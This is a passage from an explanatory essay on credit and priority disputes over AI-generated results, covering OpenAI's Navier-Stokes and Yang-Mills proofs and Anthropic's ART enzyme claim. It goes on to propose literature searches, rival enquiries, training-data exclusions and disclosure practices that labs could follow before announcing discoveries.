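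The two proofs are of limited use as evidence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the approaches "appear to be different". This is clearly true for the Euler equations, because OpenAI's agents proved blow-up without any external force. But Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes was similar to the pair's.

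Both methods descend from the work of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, which could explain their similarity without a leak. The external force isn't very suspicious either. The official problem allows one in statements C and D, and OpenAI says it gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others. A team trying every version would have tried those with a force. The two groups' shared public source weakens the case for a leak here, just as the public phage genomes do for ART.

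OpenAI says the pair's work did affect it in another way. Altman confirmed that the effort began because of rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a Millennium problem, and OpenAI later realised that the rumour it had heard was related to Alpöge and Buckmaster. Hearing that a problem has been solved is useful even without the proof, because it makes an expensive attempt look worthwhile. Nobody has reported that Anthropic's biologists heard a similar rumour about jumbotrons.

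In his first message to Alpöge, OpenAI's Bubeck wrote that "all the academic accolades" should go to Alpöge and Buckmaster, and the company recognised their priority on the forced Euler equations. The talks still broke down. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked to remove Alpöge as an author. Bubeck says he never asked to take Alpöge off his own work. He says he only remarked that it would be simpler if Alpöge didn't work for Anthropic, when they were discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof with Buckmaster as lead author. Both accounts could refer to authorship of the rewrite, so they may be less contradictory than they sound. Bubeck also admitted asking why anyone would risk their career by going public, and apologised for it.

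Bubeck also said in his first message that the model had produced the proof "with very little human input". The company's published account describes considerably more. Its people set easier problems alongside the Millennium ones, moved agents to Navier–Stokes once the Euler result came in, and used Codex to combine the best ideas from different groups. They were certainly directing the work, though none of these steps involved doing fluid dynamics. Anthropic's announcement of ART similarly left out human direction.

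The dispute spread beyond the people involved. On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition between AI companies could damage the subject. Ten days later, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett questioned the importance of the result. By Howlett's account, the proof seems eligible for the prize only through a "controversial loophole", presumably the outside force. Like Harrington with ART, Howlett accepted that the result was right but asked whether it was the one people cared about.

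### Which case elDiario.es meant by "also"

According to the headline of Martínez Ron's article of 30 September, a Spanish biologist "también" (also) suspected that AI had robbed him of his ideas, but the headline did not identify anyone else who did. The most likely candidate is the Navier–Stokes dispute, which was three weeks old and had been prominent in Spain because of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Público had already run an EFE story, *OpenAI asegura que su IA resolvió uno de los Problemas del Milenio* (2026), which mentioned doubts about whether the AI had copied other people's research.

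Within that dispute, Buckmaster is a better match than the two Spaniards. Like Mestre, he wondered what had happened to private drafts, whereas Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their ideas and wanted a citation, and Martínez-Zoroa rejected the word plagiarism. The word "also" doesn't have to mean that the earlier person was Spanish. This is still an inference from the timing and the subject.

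The same uncertainty affects MIT Technology Review's article on ART. According to Newsroom America's summary, *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim*, an unnamed mathematician accused OpenAI's models of using some of his work without credit. He is probably Buckmaster, but the description fits neither complaint well. Buckmaster said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used his data, and the work that clearly went uncredited was Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's. As with "stolen" in the headlines about Mestre, a suspicion had become an accusation by the time other journalists summarised it.

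### The Yang–Mills proof

In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, the form without matter particles, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem. The other half, the "mass gap", concerns the lightest particle the theory allows. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the carriers of the strong nuclear force.

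This time OpenAI gave its material to outside experts before the public saw it. The physicist David Gross chaired the committee, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Its task included judging whether the result was correct and whether the attribution was fair. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported on 25 November that the proof had passed their review, but that the earlier work on which the construction rests "is not properly credited". They didn't name that work or mention a correction by OpenAI, so it isn't clear who should have been credited or how much of the argument came from them.

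The committee also found that the theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory in question was Yang–Mills theory. A computer had confirmed the proof, but a proof checker can't catch this problem because it confirms only the theorem it is given. In early November Douglas and colleagues were still checking that the definitions in the Lean version matched the usual ones in physics and mathematics. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed those too.

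The committee members' judgment on credit deserves a lot of weight. They accepted the mathematics, so they had no reason to credit human researchers just to console them, and Jaffe had co-written the official description of the problem. The dispute also came less than three months after OpenAI had to add Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa to its Navier–Stokes paper. The company clearly still had no reliable way to trace what its models build on.

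### Three kinds of failure

These disputes involve three kinds of failure. In the first, the result was already published and the company didn't know. In the second, the result was new but depended on public work that the company didn't acknowledge. In the third, somebody had shared unpublished earlier work with the company's product, so the AI that produced the result may have been exposed to it.

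| Dispute | Kind of failure | Who raised it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-scientist | Uncredited foundations, mainly in the press | *New Scientist* | Penadés explained what was already public |
| Erdős problems | Missed literature | Thomas Bloom | Weil and Bubeck deleted their posts |
| Navier–Stokes, published ideas | Uncredited foundations | Riehl and Spanish mathematicians | OpenAI added citations |
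| Navier–Stokes, drafts in Codex | Possible private exposure | Buckmaster | OpenAI conceded it couldn't rule out an indirect link |
| Yang–Mills | Uncredited foundations | The outside committee | No known correction |
| ART | Possible private exposure | Mestre | Anthropic denied training on transcripts |

In every case, people outside the company raised the problem. When the earlier work was public, they could usually point to it publicly, and the company could fix the mistake within days by deleting a post or adding a reference. The two complaints about private drafts remain unresolved because the evidence is in the companies' training data.

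The ART dispute resembles the Codex complaint. Mestre, like Buckmaster, had used a company's product for a long time, put unpublished drafts into it, and then saw the company announce something close to his work. In both cases the company says nobody looked at the drafts. Unless an earlier paper turns up, ART doesn't look like a case of overlooked literature. Failure to credit earlier work is also a smaller issue, because Anthropic acknowledged the previous studies of the enzyme.

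Mestre's position is weaker than Buckmaster's in one important respect, because he has published nothing about the array. Buckmaster and Alpöge published their proof before OpenAI did, so anyone can read it, and OpenAI accepts their priority for it. OpenAI knew that a rival result might exist and contacted the pair before its announcement, but there is no sign that Anthropic had heard of the Copenhagen work before 27 September.

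Anthropic's position on a possible leak is somewhat stronger than OpenAI's because it denies that Claude trained on any user transcripts, while OpenAI denied only that it had accessed specific users' data. If both statements are accurate, a leak through training is less likely for ART than for Navier–Stokes. But Anthropic's denial is also broader, so even one of Mestre's chats in the training data would disprove it.

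Anthropic had some warning that people would ask whether users' conversations could have contributed to the ART find. One of its employees was a party to the Navier–Stokes dispute, which was in newspapers around the world 15 days before the company announced ART. The announcement did not address the question.

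## What a lab could check before announcing a discovery

Before announcing a discovery, a lab can search the published record, ask the few groups that might already have the result, and find out whether its own users' work could have influenced the finding. For ART, these checks would have taken little work compared with a search by 950 agents and months of bench work.

### Searching what is already public

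Anthropic did part of this, but the same agent made the discovery and searched the literature. If it thought of the array as "tandem repeats beside an RT", it would probably have searched for those words and missed a paper that used others. A second searcher, human or AI, should start afresh and look for an earlier description.

| Where to look | What to look for in the case of ART | What a search would miss |
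|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | The array, including in figures and supplementary files | Descriptions under another name |
| Theses | Dissertations from groups that study bacterial RTs | Unfinished or embargoed ones |
| Conference abstracts | Talks on jumbo phages, retrons and phage defence | Anything said aloud or shown only on a slide |
| Patents | The array's DNA in the sequence listings | Most applications from the last 18 months |
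| Sequence databases | Notes on the repeats in the phage genomes | Observations that nobody submitted |
| Structure databases | Proteins shaped like the enzyme or its partner | The array, which encodes no protein |

Patent offices normally publish an application 18 months after the first filing, so a patent search on 23 September 2026 would have missed most applications first filed after March 2025. A group that saw the repeats in the summer of 2025 could have filed an application that was still unpublished on that date.

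The lab should also record the date of each database search. Yoon and colleagues write that sequence databases now double every four years, or grow by about 19% a year. A search run a year ago would therefore have missed about a sixth of the sequences available today.

Some drafts are public without their authors knowing. The Mathstodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) posted a statement by the third author of a mathematics paper, who had discovered that someone put an unfinished version online in January 2025. The author believes AI models took it in about 18 months later. In July 2026 a graduate student sent the author a 37-page AI-written comparison of the draft with a seven-page AI paper. It was good enough that the author used it to correct a typo. A model can evidently compare two documents in detail once somebody has both, but that person first has to know that the other document exists.

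### How well automated novelty checks work

Automated checks are useful for finding candidates but too unreliable to certify that something is new. *Beyond "Not Novel Enough"* (Afzal, Nakov, Hope and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that extracts a paper's claims, retrieves related work and compares the two. On 182 submissions to a machine-learning conference, its verdicts on novelty matched the human reviewers' 75.3% of the time. This figure doesn't measure accuracy, because the reviewers could also have been wrong.

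*Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation* (2025) describes a different method. A program represents ideas as points, with similar ideas close together, then compares how crowded the area around a new idea is with the areas around its neighbours. The method scored 0.820 in computer science and 0.765 in biomedicine, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The biomedical score means the method would rank a novel idea above an unoriginal one about 77% of the time. The test sets had no expert labels, so performance on a real dispute could be worse.

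These systems compare texts, and most were built for computer science. They would miss a paper on another topic that showed the ART array in a supplementary figure. Searching by genome would work better. Europe PMC, a free archive of life-science papers, tags database identifiers in the full text of many articles, so a biologist could find and read the papers that mention the phages with ART arrays. This search would still miss many supplementary files.

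A lab can also estimate how many relevant papers its search missed, with a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose one searcher finds 12 relevant papers, another finds 10, and eight are on both lists. The second searcher found two-thirds of the first one's papers. If the second searcher also found two-thirds of all relevant papers, there are about 15 in total. Together the two found 14, so about one is missing. This method underestimates the number missing if both searchers tend to miss the same papers, as two copies of one model might.

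A thorough search would probably not have found an earlier description of the ART array, since no critic has named one, but it would have produced a list of people to ask.

### Asking the groups most likely to know

Mestre should have been on that list. Yoon and colleagues mention retrons in their introduction, and Mestre had co-written a classification of them. Shipman, who later said that many people knew about these systems, also works on retrons. Anthropic could have emailed both of the scientists who later challenged its account in the New York Times. Grant databases such as the US government's NIH RePORTER and the EU's CORDIS would have helped it find groups with work under way but no papers yet.

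A useful question to another group gives away the finding. For example, "Have you seen repeats beside an RT in jumbo phages?" reveals most of the discovery. To protect itself, the lab can first run its draft through a hash function, which turns a file into a short fingerprint, and publish the fingerprint. Nobody can recover the draft from the fingerprint, but the lab can later show that the two match. The other group does the same with its own records before opening the lab's message.

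Mathematicians have done something similar. In February 2026, a group that included Martin Hairer posted *First Proof*, a test for AI made up of ten research questions and their encrypted answers. The group unlocked the answers about a week later, so everyone could see that the answers had existed before any AI tried the questions.

Exchanging fingerprints would have been very useful in the ART dispute. As Recul points out, no outsider can compare the two sides' evidence. If Mestre had fingerprinted his files on the repeats before reading Anthropic's draft, he could have proved what he already knew.

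If the other group does have the result, the lab can offer an acknowledgment, papers published side by side, or a joint paper. A small group that has worked on something for four years would reasonably want more than an acknowledgment. The lab should set a deadline so that the other group can't hold up the announcement indefinitely. Google's Project Zero, which looks for security flaws, normally gives a software company 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. Two to four weeks seems enough for ART, since Mestre's objection appeared in a newspaper four days after the announcement.

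### What asking would cost

The delay is the smallest drawback, because the lab can continue its experiments during the enquiry. The risk that a competitor publishes first is more serious, but it seems tolerable based on figures from structural biology. About 5% of projects in that field ended up in a race, and the loser got 21% fewer citations. Even if all of that risk fell within the few weeks of waiting, the expected loss would be 0.05 × 0.21, or about 1% of the paper's citations.

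That calculation leaves out the risk of alerting rivals that there is something to find. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes began with only a rumour. It also leaves out the headline, which matters much more to a company than citations and goes only to whoever is first. A lab that finds this risk unacceptable could post its preprint before writing to anyone. It would keep its priority, but the other group would have less to gain from a joint paper.

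The recipients also take a risk, because a company with hundreds of agents could develop a small group's hint much faster than the group could. Some biologists might sensibly refuse to answer. Recipients may also have questions of their own. According to *anaguma's Shortform* (anaguma, 2024), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, Buckmaster asked OpenAI his question about the Codex drafts on a call. A lab that contacts a rival who is also a customer should know the answer to such a question before the call.

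### The dilemma over users' conversations

In early September, Anthropic could have searched its users' conversations for RTs beside repeats to learn whether anyone had already found ART, and it might well have found Mestre's. But the company would have been going through biologists' private drafts to see how they overlapped with its own research, which is the kind of intrusion he is worried about. Finding nothing would also have been useful to the company, because it would have suggested that no customer was close and that there was no hurry.

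The search might also be unlawful. Under EU data protection law, a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't reuse it for an incompatible one, and few people would expect a chatbot company to check their chats for competing discoveries.

If the company doesn't look, though, it may announce as new something that a customer has already described to its product.

Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations without having staff read them, wouldn't help here. The company described it in December 2024. It uses Claude to summarise chats and group them by topic. To protect privacy, it hides groups below a minimum size, so it would hide a topic that only a few people discuss, such as one laboratory's unpublished enzyme.

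**Excluding conversations from training.** The simplest way to avoid the dilemma is to keep users' conversations out of the training data for any model used for research. The lab then doesn't need to know what users wrote, because the model can't have learned it from them. On 28 September, Haberler's *Mestre, Claude'un enzim keşfinde kendi bulgularından yararlanıldığından kuşkulanıyor* (2026) reported Anthropic's denial, in which the company said this was already true of Claude. The denial would have been more persuasive if the announcement had included it, along with a sentence on how the company had checked.

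To work, the exclusion has to cover chats that users rated and any synthetic text from earlier models that trained on chats. But companies want to use conversations to improve their products. A lab could keep a version of the model from before it added any conversations and use that version for research, which would cost much less than training a second model from scratch.

A lab also needs a barrier between its scientists and its users' transcripts. Investment banks use a similar barrier to separate the people who advise companies from the people who trade shares, and US law requires brokers to have written policies against misusing confidential information. Anthropic says its molecular biologists can't see user transcripts, but it hasn't published the policy or had anyone outside the company confirm this.

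If a lab excluded users' work from training, that work didn't shape the model. But a user may still have had the result first, and the lab can learn that only by asking users.

**An independent auditor** bound to secrecy could search the training data for the finding. This search would be narrower than one through all users' chats, and it would address the more important question of whether the model was trained on the finding. But the lab could infer from a bare "yes" that some customer had the same result, so the auditor should first write to the customer, who could decide whether the lab learns anything. Many biologists must have asked Claude about RTs and repeats for unrelated reasons, so the auditor would need help from someone who could tell ART from DRT2. No AI company is known to have commissioned such an audit before announcing a discovery.

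Confidentiality is much less of an obstacle to a search when the user requests it. A lab could post its preprint, name a contact, and promise to check the account and the training data of anyone who says the result was theirs. Anthropic could still run this check for ART because Mestre has come forward.

The two sides could compare their findings without showing them to each other by using private set intersection, a technique that lets two parties learn which items are on both of their lists and nothing about the rest. Mestre's group and Anthropic could each enter the database identifiers of the phages in which they had found the array. But the identifiers are public, so a dishonest participant could enter every phage in the database and learn the other side's whole list. Each side would have to fix its list in advance, and a third party would have to check that both had listed their findings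 honestly.

### What Mestre proposes

Mestre would put the safeguards earlier, when a researcher starts using the tool. The proposals he gave Anadolu Ajansı in October were explicit consent, clear retention rules, separation of session data from training data, and auditable control over connectors.

If explicit consent had been required, each member of Rodríguez Mestre's group would have known whether training was on. Clear retention rules would let researchers know how long a draft remains exposed. But a short retention period could erase the group's old chats, which may be its best evidence that it made the discovery first. Anthropic already keeps raw connector content out of training, but text that a user pastes or Claude summarises is harder to separate.

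The connector proposal would probably have helped the most with this dispute. A dated log of every file Claude opened would show Mestre what had been exposed and what his group had on file at the time. If the log showed that Claude opened a draft about the repeats in 2025, it would support his claim to priority whether or not anything had leaked.

Mestre also expects researchers with sensitive work to rely more on private AI systems that send no data outside and on open-source models run by their institutions. He acknowledged that most of the genomic data behind his own work came from public databases. The group mainly needed to protect its idea of where to look and what it had noticed there. Researchers reveal that kind of information when they explain a project to a chatbot, even if they never upload a file.

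Martínez Ron reported that scientists were calling for measures, and some institutions already have them. In its *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research*, first issued in 2024, the European Commission tells researchers not to upload unpublished work to an online AI system without assurances that nobody will reuse it. It also advises research organisations to run or govern their own AI tools where possible. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health barred its grant reviewers from using generative AI to analyse applications, because uploading one would break confidentiality. These rules put most of the burden on scientists, and Mestre's proposals would move much of it to AI companies.

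### Records to release with the result

Anthropic's August 2026 report, *Claude accelerates protein design*, set a good example. It linked the initial prompt and showed the results for each of 15 targets, with success rates ranging from zero to 90%, so readers could see what people had told Claude and where it had failed.

For ART, the prompt would show how narrow the problem was, which is central to Mestre's objection to "autonomous". The number of earlier attempts should be reported with it. Yoon and colleagues cite the session transcripts as evidence, so other scientists can fairly ask to see them. The paper names the model, Mythos 5, but others also need its training cutoff date to judge whether a leak was possible. A list of the agents' tools would show whether they could search the web. Others could repeat the database search if they had the database's name and version.

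Specialists could also check the agents' other reports to see how many of the roughly 20 systems were already known. If the agents had presented six known systems as new, their judgment that ART was new would deserve less trust. If none of the systems had been known already, the literature search would seem much more reliable than any figure from the studies of automated checks suggests.

Anthropic might prefer to keep parts of the logs private because they could reveal how its harness works. It could release the logs without those parts, or show the full logs to reviewers in confidence. Withholding the prompt and the dates would be harder to justify.

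### The wording and timing of the claim

A novelty claim should describe the search behind it. Others can test the statement "We found no published description of the array or the partner gene as of 20 September 2026", especially if the searches are listed. No search can support "Claude appears to be the first to notice", because that is a claim about what every biologist has seen. 张 described ART as a system that nobody had "fully characterised" before, which would still be true if Mestre had known about the repeats for years.

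The headline deserves the most care because many people read nothing else. In its description of the page for search engines, Anthropic wrote that its agents "found an enzyme system whose function is still unknown". That would have been a better headline, because it would have avoided much of Harrington's criticism and kept the interesting part.

Anthropic publicised ART on 23 September and posted the paper to bioRxiv 18 days later. It would have been better to post the paper first. Specialists follow bioRxiv, so Mestre or a colleague would very likely have noticed a preprint about his own enzymes within 18 days, and Anthropic could have talked to him before Amodei announced a "Claude-led discovery". The company would have had priority from the day of posting, so it would have risked little beyond a reporter spotting the preprint early.

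### Correcting the record

A lab should post corrections where people will see them, with the date and what changed. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) gives 23 September as its publication date at the top of the page, but the company last modified the page on 28 October. The edit may have been trivial, but readers can't tell. bioRxiv handles this better by keeping earlier versions of a preprint available after a revision.

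Anthropic could still add a note about the Copenhagen group's unpublished claim and say whether it has compared the two findings. If Mestre later produced dated records, Anthropic could change "first to notice" to "first to publish".

Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, and other mathematicians keep a public list of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. It separates solutions for which no one has found earlier literature from those that turned out to have a published precedent, and it lists separately the cases in which AI found an old paper or formalised a known proof. The editors warn that a result can change category when someone finds a precedent, and that people seldom report the problems on which AI failed.

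In January 2026, for example, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Problem 281, and Tao thought well of it. Readers then noticed that the result also followed from two much older theorems. Pointing this out didn't require accusing anyone, and the proof was still correct and took a different route.

Biologists could keep a similar list for enzyme systems that AI agents report, with ART as an early entry marked "no published precedent found; unpublished claim from Copenhagen". It would be harder to maintain because the Erdős problems are a fixed list and each has a definite answer, whereas nobody can list in advance what unusual systems remain to be found in phage DNA.

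### Whether human laboratories do any of this

Few biology groups ask their rivals about unpublished work before announcing a discovery. A typical group searches the literature, compares its sequences with the public databases, perhaps asks a friend in the field, and publishes. If another laboratory turns out to have had the same result but not published it, most scientists call that bad luck. Someone at Anthropic could fairly ask why a company should have to do more because it used a model to search.

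That objection is reasonable when applied to checking the published record and writing to other groups, which are good practice for anyone with a big claim. The main reasons to ask more of Anthropic are the size of its audience and the speed at which its agents produce candidates. A university with a large press office should probably meet the same standard.

The checks on users' data are different because few human laboratories hold their competitors' drafts. A scientist who reviews a rival's manuscript must keep it confidential and can't use it, and journal editors are supposed to step aside when a submission competes with their own research. Anthropic sells biologists a tool for analysing data and writing papers, and since the spring of 2026 it has also competed with them. A biology group that only buys Claude doesn't have this conflict, so it doesn't need comparable checks.
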